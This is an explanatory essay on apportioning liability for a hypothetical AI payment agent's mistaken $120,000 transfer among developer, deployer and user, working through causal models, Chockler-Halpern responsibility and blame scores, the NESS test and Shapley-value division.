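# Apportioning Responsibility for AI Harm Among Developers, Deployers and Users

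## The parties, the harm and what is being divided

Apportioning responsibility for AI harm means deciding how much of the harm to assign to each of the parties, usually several, that contributed to it. A developer trains a model and releases it. A deployer builds the model into a product or service that it offers to others. A user, who may be a person or a firm, gives the system a task, and the system does something that none of them wanted. Lawyers, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have developed rules for dividing responsibility along chains like this one. Most of these rules predate AI agents, and they often conflict.

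### The base case

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A small property-management firm uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself using a language model, to pay its clients' bills. A manager gives the agent access to the bank account that holds one client's money and tells it to pay what the client owes a roofing company. The agent sends $120,000 to a different company with almost the same name. That company is insolvent, so the client never gets the money back.

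The developer had released the model knowing that it sometimes guesses when a payment instruction leaves out the account number. The deployer, a software company that sells the agent to property managers, had switched off the step in which a person confirms each payee. The user, the property firm, had given the agent bank access and an instruction that named no account. If any one of these acts had not happened, the client would have kept the money. A repaired model would have prompted the manager to specify which roofers to pay. A confirmation screen would have shown the manager the wrong name. With an account number, the model would not have had to guess. The client did nothing wrong, so the whole loss is left to divide among the developer, the deployer and the user.

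Banks are already dealing with the same issues. Albu's (2026) *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* reported that in October 2026 Bank of America was limiting AI agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that an AI authorises. The bank also wanted a human to approve money leaving an account, the step that the deployer in the base case removed. Citi did not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. Some customers had used agents anyway, and banks had detected them at work inside accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. By late November Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan were warning customers that they could be liable for their agents' mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they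 could be liable* (2026).

### Four senses of "responsible"

The question "Who was responsible for the lost money?" can have at least four meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means being a cause of the harm, even if not the only or most important one. The developer, the deployer, the user and the agent are therefore all causally responsible. The similarity between the two company names is too, since facts and events can also be causes.

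Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The deployer's role plausibly includes some checking of outgoing payments, even if no money is ever lost. Porter and colleagues would impose such a duty only if it is clear, suits the context, does not conflict with the party's other duties and is feasible. It is not feasible to expect a person to take over a self-driving car safely in under ten seconds, and it would probably not be feasible to require the property manager to watch every step of the agent's work as it happens.

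Moral responsibility requires more than causing harm. The party must also have acted voluntarily and been able to foresee what might follow. To deserve blame, it must also have fallen short of a duty. A developer that knew about the fault easily meets the foresight condition. If it told nobody, the deployer has a partial excuse, although the developer's silence doesn't change how much the deployer's act contributed to the loss.

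Legal liability means that a party can be punished or made to pay compensation. In common-law countries, the most common ground for compensation claims is negligence, which requires the victim to show that the other party owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. Other rules can make liability differ greatly from causal contribution. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that under US consumer law, giving an agent one's credentials creates a presumption that its transfers are authorised, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. If the user were a consumer paying from her own account, her dispute with the bank would therefore depend mainly on whether she had given the agent her credentials, however serious the developer's fault. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) points out that the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats AI systems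 as products but does not cover money lost solely through a payment error. A developer could therefore be an obvious cause of a 120,000-dollar loss and owe nothing under the directive.

Liability can also concentrate on one party when a harm had many causes. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, a court sentenced the safety driver for endangerment. Uber settled the family's civil case, and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent but treat the case as an example of a "liability sink", in which the person nearest to the accident bears liability that others upstream should share.

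On their account, a party must have caused a harm to be liable or to blame for it, but causing the harm is not enough for either. An employer's liability for an employee's wrongs complicates the causation requirement a little.

The agent does not fit easily into this scheme. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but cannot have duties, owe damages or deserve blame. Courts also cannot impose damages on software, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* notes, so somebody else has to pay. Ordinary people are less strict. In the mock-juror study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), about a quarter of responses assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The base-case calculations start with the three parties that can pay.

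### Causal models and tests for a cause

To determine what any party contributed, one needs to work out what would have happened otherwise, and a causal model makes this possible. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) defines a causal model as a set of variables and equations describing how each variable's value depends on the others. Background factors outside the model fix the starting values.

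For the base case, let F be 1 if the model has the fault, I be 1 if the instruction is careless and C be 1 if the confirmation step is off. Three equations then describe the accident:

- W = F × I (the agent picks the wrong payee if the model has the fault and the instruction is careless)
- T = W × C (the money leaves if the payee is wrong and nobody has to confirm it)
- L = 120,000 × T (the loss in dollars)

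In the actual case, F, I and C were all 1. To see what would have happened with the confirmation step on, we set C to 0, keep F and I at 1, and solve the equations again. W is still 1, so the agent still picks the wrong roofers, but T and L are now 0.

Chockler and Halpern remark that the equations in a causal model are typically obvious, but the choice of variables may not be. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model only has variables for who threw, both throws count as causes of the bottle breaking. Suzy's throw is the only cause if the model also has variables for whose rock hit. Whoever models an AI accident can likewise change what counts as a cause by choosing different variables.

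The simplest test for a cause is the but-for test, under which an act is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. The deployer's act passes because the client would have lost nothing if the confirmation step had been on. The developer's and the user's acts pass for similar reasons.

The but-for test fails when harm is overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened even without any one of the contributing acts. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, give the standard example from American tort law, in which two campers each leave a campfire burning and the fires merge and destroy a lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so under the but-for test neither camper caused the loss. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) calls this kind of result a causal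 responsibility gap, in which the group is causally responsible but no individual in it is.

Legal scholars devised the NESS test, which Richard Wright elaborated, to deal with such cases. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Suppose Able, Baker and Charlie all lean on Paul's parked car at a mountain lookout, and any two of them push hard enough to send it over the edge. No one's push passes the but-for test, because the other two would have sent the car over anyway. But Able and Baker together are sufficient and Baker alone is not, so Able's push is a cause. By the same reasoning, so are Baker's and Charlie's.

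The NESS test does not determine how much responsibility each party bears. Ferey and Dehez illustrate this with a bridge that collapses under sixteen or more units of weight. One person leaves six units on the bridge and two others leave three units each before a ten-unit train crosses, and the bridge collapses. With the train, the six-unit load would have been enough to cause the collapse by itself, while the two three-unit loads would have been enough only together. All three people pass the NESS test, but it provides no basis for assigning more responsibility to the person who left twice as much weight as each of the others.

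### The harm function and the baseline

A harm function provides the information needed to divide harm by amounts. For each group of parties, it gives the harm that would have occurred if only that group had acted as it did. Ferey and Dehez write this as v(S), where S is the group. Suppose three firms negligently pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a salmon pond, and the fish die once the total passes 75. The harm function then equals the full loss for all three firms together and for any pair that includes the 50-unit firm, and zero for every other group. Every value except the one for all three firms is counterfactual.

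The harm function for the base case is simpler:

- v(developer, deployer, user) = 120,000 dollars
- v(S) = 0 for every smaller group S

One of the zeros is for the group of deployer and user. The confirmation step is off and the instruction is careless, but the developer has repaired the model, so the agent asks which roofers the manager meant and transfers no money.

Both tests for a cause can be expressed in this notation. A party passes the but-for test if removing it from the full group reduces the harm from its full amount to zero. Applying the NESS test means looking for a smallest sufficient group, one that produces the harm but would not do so if it lost any member. In the base case, the only such group contains all three parties. Adding irrelevant people does not affect the analysis. Ferey and Dehez imagine adding to the story of Paul's car a man who was speeding on a distant highway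 at the time, and he drops out because he never changes the value of any group.

Each counterfactual value depends on a baseline, which is what a party is imagined to have done instead. Ferey and Dehez suppose that the parties outside the group did not act wrongfully, and they set the harm in the normal course of events to zero. The base case follows them, so the baseline is careful conduct: a repaired model, a working confirmation step and an instruction with an account number in it. One could instead imagine that the party had not acted at all, or that someone else had taken its place. The choice can change the values a great deal. If the deployer would otherwise have bought a rival's model with the same fault, then on a replacement baseline v(deployer, user) is 120,000 dollars instead of zero, and the developer's act made no difference to the client. The deployer's act still did, since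 a working confirmation step would have stopped the payment whichever model was in use. The mathematics works with any of these baselines, so the choice has to be justified on other grounds.

### Four ways to divide

One view measures how close each party came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before the harm depended on that party's act alone. This measures causal responsibility. Their companion measure, the degree of blame, also accounts for what the party knew or ought to have known. They do not offer either measure as a verdict on moral responsibility, because both leave out the party's intentions and the alternatives open to it.

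A second view uses the Shapley value, which averages the harm that a party adds over every order in which the parties could join the group. Ferey and Dehez treat this average as a measure of the party's causal responsibility and propose it as a benchmark for dividing legal liability for damages, for instance when one liable party has paid the victim in full and wants the others to repay their shares.

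Others would also base each party's liability on a causal quantity, the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred if that party had kept to its baseline while the others acted as they did.

The last view divides legal liability by fault, according to how far each party fell short of the duty of care that came with its role. It is the closest of the four views to ordinary moral blame.

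None of the four divides the role duties themselves, which have to be settled before anyone can say who breached them. The views can also be combined. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that adds the Shapley value to causal models like Chockler and Halpern's to distribute blame. A party can also have more than one score. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a separate number between 0 and 1 for each combination of party, harmful event and dimension of responsibility, with openly recorded weights for how much each dimension counts.

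## Measuring how close each party came to being decisive

Most tests for causation have only two results, yes or no. Chockler and Halpern (2004) wanted a finer measure and motivated it with an election. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 6–5, each of his six supporters made the difference, because one switched vote would have elected Mr. G. If he wins 11–0, switching any one vote would not have changed the result, so the but-for test identifies no cause, even though eleven people plainly elected him.

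A voter's degree of responsibility for the result is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must change before that voter's own vote becomes decisive. If Mr. B wins 11–0, five of his other supporters would have to switch first, so each voter scores 1/6. If he wins 6–5, no other vote has to change, so each of his six supporters scores 1. If he wins 1001–0, each voter scores 1/501. Anyone who voted for Mr. G scores 0 for Mr. B's victory.

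### The definition, step by step

The measure rests on a definition of "actual cause" that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An act is an actual cause of an outcome in a causal model if three conditions hold:

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. The model's variables can be split into two groups, one containing the act and whatever carries its influence to the outcome, the other containing everything else. There is some way of setting the second group so that (a) the outcome disappears if the act changes too, and (b) the outcome still occurs if the act stays as it was, even after resetting any of the other variables in the first group to their actual values.
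3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Suzy's throwing a rock and sneezing is not a cause of the bottle breaking, because the throw is enough.

Part (a) applies the but-for test to an altered scenario. Part (b) ensures that the alteration alone doesn't change the outcome. If Mr. B wins 11–0 and we move five votes other than voter 1's to Mr. G, the count becomes 6–5. Mr. B then loses if voter 1 also switches and wins if voter 1 doesn't, so voter 1's vote is a cause of his win.

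Here, k is the smallest number of variables in the second group that must be changed from their actual values. An act that is not a cause scores 0.

In the base case, all three acts pass the but-for test as things stand, so k is 0 for each. The developer, the deployer and the user each score 1, for a total of 3.

That total looks odd, but there is a good argument for it. Each party could have prevented the loss single-handedly, and this stays true however many others could have prevented it too. Suppose the loss had also required a bank to ignore a mismatch between the payee's name and the account. The bank would score 1, and nobody else's score would fall. Chockler and Halpern cite a standard principle of American tort law to similar effect: a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. (The principle sits less well with their scores below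 1, as they acknowledge.)

A low score also means that the outcome had backup causes, so Chockler and Halpern suggest using the score to measure how fault-tolerant a system is. If a component's degree of responsibility for a good outcome is 1, the outcome fails when the component does. If it is 1/3, the system can survive any two simultaneous failures. In the base case, the three careless parties each have a degree of 1 for the loss. If all three had been careful, each one's care would have had a degree of only 1/3 for the client keeping the money, because the other two would both have had to slip before it mattered.

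Another argument for the definition is that it is more exact than its rivals. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with the NESS test. In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison acts. Poisoning the tea and drinking it still look sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause. Richard Wright answers that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that the test never defines "sufficient", so it gives no rule for when to add such conditions or when to stop. In a causal model, the equations determine what follows from what.

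### Why the scores do not add up

The winning voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 6 for a 6–5 vote and 11/6 for an 11–0 vote. Halpern warns that although the degree of responsibility lies between 0 and 1, it "does not act like probability at all". The measure describes one party's position relative to the outcome, and its definition does not require one party's score to fall when another's rises. Chockler and Halpern think "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

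Chockler and Halpern are cautious about converting responsibility scores into damages. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment. If one rock is enough to break it, each thrower scores 1/2. If it takes both, each scores 1. Chockler and Halpern leave open whether each should pay $50 in the first case. They note that under joint and several liability, Ned could collect the full $100 from Suzy if Billy had no money.

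Dividing each score by the total would make the scores add up to 1. In the base case, each party's share is then 1/3, or $40,000, and the client recovers exactly $120,000. The division never changes how the parties rank by responsibility.

But rescaling loses much of what the measure was meant to show. The two throwers now split the loss $50 each whether the bottle needed one rock or two, so the shares no longer show whether either thrower could have saved it. Rescaling also brings back dilution. Adding the careless bank to the base case lowers each party's share to $30,000, so the original three each pay $10,000 less because a fourth party was also careless. Chockler and Halpern do not propose rescaling, and the argument for scoring each party 1 does not support it.

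The raw scores are also coarse. A voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both score 1, though the second is arguably less responsible because 99 other people also voted for the winner. Chockler and Halpern mention that Halpern was working with the economist Itzhak Gilboa on a definition using the Shapley value to distinguish these cases.

They also suggest weighting the variables. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch, which can bear 999, collapses. Intuitively, the first person is more responsible. Their preprint gives each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and proposes to fix this by dividing the weight of a party's own variable by the sum of that weight and the weight of the other variables that have to change. The 1/2 appears to be a slip. Removing either person's garbage saves the porch, so nothing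 else has to change, and both people score 1 with or without weights. The weights would matter if the porch could bear only 50 pounds, because either load would then be enough to collapse it, and the scores would be 0.9 and 0.1. Weighting therefore separates large contributors from small ones only when the harm is overdetermined, and it would make no difference in the base case.

Halpern later called this "admittedly a naive definition" and listed alternatives. One is to use 1/2<sup>k</sup>, so that responsibility falls faster as more changes are needed. Another counts how many different changes would make the party decisive. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both back Mr. B. The 8 votes can be split between candidates. The voter with 3 votes scores 1/2 under the standard definition and 3/8 under this one, because three of the eight ways of changing the other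 voter's votes would make the voter with 3 decisive.

### What each party knew

A degree of responsibility takes the facts as given. The degree of blame also allows for uncertainty. To compute it, one lists the situations that the party considered possible before acting, works out the degree of responsibility that the act would have in each, and averages these according to how probable the party thought each situation was:

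blame = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and nine hold blanks, and nobody knows which one is live. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each thought there was a one-in-ten chance that his rifle was the live one, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

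Suppose, for illustration, that the developer knows the model guesses. It thinks there is a 40% chance that a given deployer has switched off confirmation and, independently, a 50% chance that a given instruction omits the account number. The developer's act causes a loss only if both are true, so its degree of blame for a loss on that payment is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The deployer knows that confirmation is off but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the model guesses. If it also puts the chance of an omitted account number at 50%, its degree of blame is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The user could not have known of the fault and assigns it zero probability, so the user's degree of blame is 0, even though their degree of responsibility is 1.

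A warning changes these figures. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a die that causes damage if someone rolls the same number five times in a row, a 0.01% chance, and argues that a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility from the designer to the user. Suppose the developer had told everyone that the model guesses. The developer could then expect more care, say a 20% chance that confirmation is off and a 10% chance of an incomplete instruction. Suppose also that the user can see there is no confirmation screen and sends the careless instruction anyway.

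| Party | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame, no warning | Degree of blame, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Deployer | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| User | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The warning lowers the developer's degree of blame because it makes the accident less likely, and raises the user's because the user now knows what will happen. The measure therefore reproduces the shift from developer to user, but the developer's decrease need not equal the user's increase.

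A developer who knew about the fault gets only 0.2 because the score is for one payment. If the developer expects twenty unrelated clients to make one payment each, with the same odds, the chance that its fault causes at least one loss is about 99%, and that is its degree of blame for there being any loss. A developer's blame can therefore look small or large depending on whether one asks about a loss to a particular client or to any client. The second question seems at least as relevant for a company that releases one model to many customers.

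The result also depends on whose knowledge the formula uses, and from what time. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the side effect, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that he should have known about it, since the literature documents it, and should have checked the patient's blood pressure. If the formula uses that knowledge, his degree of blame is high. One could also use what the doctor believed after the death. All three versions have supporters in legal theory, and the mathematics can't settle which one to use. In the base case, the deployer's 0.05 would rise sharply if a court decided that a competent software company would have tested the model before switching off confirmation.

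In one example, Chockler and Halpern do convert a degree of blame into dollars. Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300, so before anyone falls ill, the expected cost of the spraying to Glenn is $30. Glenn then catches a cold. There is a two-in-three chance that he would have caught it anyway, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. The same approach could work for an AI accident in which no one can tell from the logs whether the model's fault caused the particular loss.

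Blame in this sense leaves out what a party wanted. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) adds a utility function, which records how good or bad each outcome is, and also uses it to define intention.

### The choice of variables

The choice of variables determines whether Billy's throw counts as a cause when Suzy's rock arrives first, and it also affects Suzy's degree of responsibility. In the introduction to their paper, Chockler and Halpern set it at 1/2, because Billy's throw has to be removed before hers becomes decisive. In a later example, it is 1/2 in the coarse model, which records only who threw, but 1 in the finer model, which also records whose rock hit. In the finer model, one can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, so the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, and nothing else has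 to change.

This means imagining that Billy, who never misses, throws at an intact bottle and misses. Chockler and Halpern let the modeller rule out unreasonable settings like this one, which returns Suzy's score to 1/2. Her score has doubled and then halved, although the events stayed the same.

Because k counts variables, splitting one act into several can also change the score. Suppose Suzy throws one rock and Billy throws two, all three hit together, and any one is enough. If a single variable represents Billy's throwing, Suzy scores 1/2. If each of his rocks has its own variable, two variables have to change before her throw is decisive, and she scores 1/3.

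Whether a party counts as a cause also depends on which values the variables can take. Halpern discusses a case of Wright's in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. If the first defendant could only discharge everything or nothing, the second is not a cause. If the first could have discharged 4 units instead, the second is a cause. Halpern suggests looking at the options the first defendant really had, which would be two with a switch and many with a valve.

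He regards this dependence as an advantage. People who disagree about a cause have to state their models, and can then argue about which one better describes the world. After a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash, a road engineer may model the sharp bend and a politician the drinking age, and each may learn something useful. This defence is reasonable when the purpose is to prevent the next accident, but weaker when the modeller is also a defendant. A deployer's expert could leave out the confirmation step, and the deployer could then not be a cause under that model.

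Halpern's refinement ranks situations by how normal they are and considers only changes that lead to situations at least as normal as the actual one. He concedes that this gives the modeller even more freedom, since the right ranking can make any claim of causation false. Legal standards can limit that freedom. If a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, the belt can count as a cause of the death if it was weaker than the legal standard requires. If it met the standard, the extreme forces of the crash would be blamed instead. A recognised standard for payment agents could likewise limit the modeller's freedom in choosing the base case.

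The scores in the base case are fairly safe from these problems because each act passes the but-for test, and adding detail about how the payment went through does not change that. The problems arise when causes are redundant, for instance when another supplier's model would have made the same mistake.

### Halpern's revised definition

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed the second condition. When testing an act, one may now hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. This makes part (b) unnecessary. In the finer model, Suzy's throw is still a cause, since one can hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, and Billy's throw is still not a cause.

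The change is clearest when either of two events would have been enough. Lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. Under the original definition both are causes, but under the revised one only the two together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". If the fire needed both, each would be a cause under either definition, because both definitions count anything that passes the but-for test as a cause. The developer, the deployer and the user therefore all remain causes.

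The revision also removes some strange results. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. These two changes give A a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Under the revised definition, A's degree of responsibility is 0. The AI equivalent would be a developer whose faulty model sat unused on the deployer's server while a different model lost the money.

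Some cases remain awkward. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are causes. If it takes 50, neither company is a cause alone, but the two together are. If it takes 80, A is the only cause, and B is not part of any cause. Halpern notes that, in law, we would typically want to count B as well, and suggests using the degree of blame. For example, if B had thought A equally likely to dump 100 kilograms or 40, B's degree of blame would be 1/2, because its 60 kilograms would have been decisive only if A dumped 40.

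*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) agrees that the revision handles most of the counterexamples to a NESS definition, but presents two types of example on which the revision fails and defends a different version of NESS. Halpern's later book, however, contains three definitions and presents the revision as the best, according to a review for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS).

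The degree of responsibility carries over with a small adjustment, becoming 1 divided by the number of variables in the smallest cause that includes the act. Lightning and a match get 1/2 each when either alone would have been enough, and a voter in an 11–0 vote still gets 1/6, because six votes have to change together to reverse the result.

Recent software for investigating failures uses this version. *AUDITA* (2026) audits groups of AI agents that send each other messages. It first tests whether a message in fact helped to produce the bad outcome. If so, it replays the episode with that message changed and other events held fixed, then grades the message by its degree of responsibility. Each party gets the highest grade of any of its messages, so sending ten bad messages can earn the same grade as sending one. *AUDITA* also states that the grades are not shares and "need not sum to one".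 When the models and tools allow exact replay, the system can miss causes but does not make false accusations, which is probably the better way to err when the evidence is used against a company.

Engineers have applied the same measure to physical systems. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) estimates it by sampling, since exact calculation is impractical. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026), which explains crashes by the obstacles involved, also considers how far a change departs from what actually happened. The formula 1/(k+1) leaves this out, so typing an account number and repairing a language model each count as one change.

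*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* adds operators for the degree of responsibility to a formal logic for systems that involve chance. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) had earlier used the degrees of responsibility and blame to work out which team members were responsible when a shared plan failed.

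### Errors that the AI should have flagged

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt the approach to systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. They argue that an AI should be judged by what a responsible AI ought to have taken into account, whereas existing methods judge it by what actually happened or was likely to happen.

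One proposal uses two measures. The first applies to a whole system and is the increase in the probability of a bad outcome when people use the AI instead of deciding everything themselves, less an allowance if the AI saves money. The second sorts individual errors by what a person working alone would have done. An error is avoidable if the person would have got the case right, and inevitable if the person would have made the same mistake. The AI and whoever designed the mechanism for flagging cases are responsible for avoidable errors. The person is responsible for inevitable errors if the AI flagged the case; otherwise, the AI and the designer are.

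In the first case study, GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of essays by eighth-grade students. Agreement with the true grades was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Qi and colleagues subtract this from 1 and report a degree of blameworthiness of 0.522. But they define blameworthiness by how much the AI raised the probability of a bad outcome. A shortfall in agreement is not a probability, so 0.522 doesn't really fit their definition and cannot be read as the added chance of a wrong grade.

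The second case study used 5,863 chest X-rays, labelled as showing pneumonia or not. A simple neural network made the diagnosis when it was confident and otherwise passed the image to a stronger neural network, which stood in for a doctor. The F1 score, an accuracy measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.896 when the stronger network did everything and 0.831 when the two worked together. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. The stand-in for the doctor was therefore responsible for the last 2. Real doctors get tired and defer to software, so the counts demonstrate the method more than they provide evidence about hospitals.

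Qi and colleagues depart from Chockler and Halpern in how they treat the 83 unflagged errors. Flagging those images would have changed nothing, because the reviewer would have made the same mistake. Qi and colleagues accept that the failure to flag had no causal effect but still assign responsibility, because they hold that an AI should always consider asking for help. These cases make up more than half of the errors in the study. For them, the rule punishes a breach of duty rather than measuring a contribution to harm, so it is closer to dividing responsibility by fault.

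Their scheme would also treat the base case differently. The agent never asked for help, and a manager paying the bill by hand would presumably have noticed the wrong name, so the error was avoidable. Responsibility would go to the AI and to the designer of the flagging mechanism. That could mean the developer, whose model guessed when it should have asked, or the deployer, which removed the confirmation screen. The scheme has no rule for dividing the loss between them. The user, who scores 1 under Chockler and Halpern's measure, would bear no responsibility, even for leaving the account number out of the instruction.

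## Dividing the whole harm with the Shapley value

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the developer, the deployer and the user a score of 1 each for the lost $120,000, and a court would need another rule to turn those scores into the amount each party owes. The Shapley value gives those amounts directly, and they always sum to the whole loss. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to work out what a player could reasonably expect from a cooperative game, in which each group of players can secure a certain amount by working together. The same method divides a harm when the harm function replaces the amounts that groups can secure.

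### The formula and the base case

Imagine that everyone starts out careful and that the parties then switch to their actual conduct one at a time. Each switch adds some amount of harm, possibly zero. A party's Shapley value is the amount that its own switch adds, averaged over every order in which the parties could switch:

share of party i = sum over all groups S that include i of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

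Here n is the number of parties, s is the number in group S, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which the other members of S join first and i joins next. With three parties, it is 1/3 if i joins first, 1/3 if i joins last, and 1/6 for each of the two parties that could join before i if i joins second.

In the base case there are six orders:

| Order of joining | Developer adds | Deployer adds | User adds |
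|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, deployer, user | 0 | 0 | $120,000 |
| Developer, user, deployer | 0 | $120,000 | 0 |
| Deployer, developer, user | 0 | 0 | $120,000 |
| Deployer, user, developer | $120,000 | 0 | 0 |
| User, developer, deployer | 0 | $120,000 | 0 |
| User, deployer, developer | $120,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The client loses the money only if all three parties are careless, so whoever joins last adds the full $120,000. Each party comes last in two of the six orders. These orders are only a way of calculating and don't reflect who acted first.

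The Shapley value dilutes the others' shares when another careless party joins, as rescaling Chockler and Halpern's scores did. Any rule whose shares add up to a fixed loss has to lower somebody's share when a new party takes on part of it.

### The axioms and tort law

The case for using this average rests on four conditions, or axioms, that only the Shapley value meets together:

- Adding-up: the shares sum to exactly the whole harm.
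- Equal treatment: two parties that add the same amounts to every group pay the same.
- Nothing for a party that never adds harm: if a party's act makes no difference to any group, it pays nothing.
- Additivity: if the same parties cause two losses, dividing each loss separately and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing the combined loss.

*How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) argues that the axioms behind the Shapley value agree with fundamental principles of tort law. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) develops the legal side. The adding-up axiom is the easiest to match to tort law, since a victim should recover the whole loss and, punitive damages aside, no more. Lawyers also widely accept that nobody should pay for a loss to which their wrong did not contribute.

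Equal treatment is more contentious. Ferey and Dehez quote the economist Peyton Young, who warned that equal treatment is implausible when the parties differ in some other way that should affect the division. In the base case, the three parties add identical amounts to every group, so they bear equal shares even if the developer was reckless and the user merely hurried. Weights, discussed below, are meant to fix this.

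Additivity has the least obvious legal counterpart. The philosophers Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, reject it for single events because combining two situations produces an entirely different structure of causes, so there is no reason to expect the new shares to follow from the old ones. This is a fair point about causes, but Young derived the Shapley value without assuming additivity. He proved that it is the only rule whose shares sum to the whole harm, that treats equals equally, and that never lowers a party's share when the amounts that party adds stay the same or rise. Anyone who rejects additivity must therefore also reject one of these conditions, and the last is hard to reject if shares should reflect what each party contributed.

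### Losses that build on one another

In the base case, a single loss would not have happened without all three parties. Often, though, the harm grows in stages. Ferey and Dehez model such cases as "sequential liability games", in which each party adds an immediate loss and no later loss would have happened without the earlier wrongful acts.

Suppose the property firm pays the roofers in three instalments of $30,000, $30,000 and $60,000. This time the instruction is complete, but the model still picks the wrong company, and the first instalment is lost. The bank alerts the deployer that the payee's name and account do not match. The deployer ignores the alert, and the second instalment is lost too. The third is large enough to need the manager's confirmation, and the manager approves it without reading the name. If the deployer had acted on the alert, it would have corrected the payee, and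 the manager could not have approved the wrong one.

The harm function is then:

- v(developer) = v(developer, user) = $30,000
- v(developer, deployer) = $60,000
- v(developer, deployer, user) = $120,000
- v(S) = 0 for every group without the developer

This case has the form that Ferey and Dehez give for three parties. The user's carelessness adds no harm when only the developer has also been careless, because the deployer's carelessness is a necessary step between the two. Averaging the harm each party adds over the six possible orders of the parties gives $65,000 for the developer, $35,000 for the deployer and $20,000 for the user.

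There is a quicker way to get these figures. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, describes a method due to the economist John Harsanyi, which breaks a game into amounts that belong to particular groups and splits each amount equally within its group. Here the amounts are just the three instalments:

| Loss | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instalment, $30,000 | $30,000 | 0 | 0 |
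| Second instalment, $30,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | 0 |
| Third instalment, $60,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $65,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 |

The developer pays most because all three losses depended on its fault, while two depended on the deployer's mistake and one on the user's. If each party instead paid for the full loss that its own mistake added, the user would owe $60,000. Ferey and Dehez argue that this would be unfair to the later parties, because without the original wrong there would have been nothing for them to make worse.

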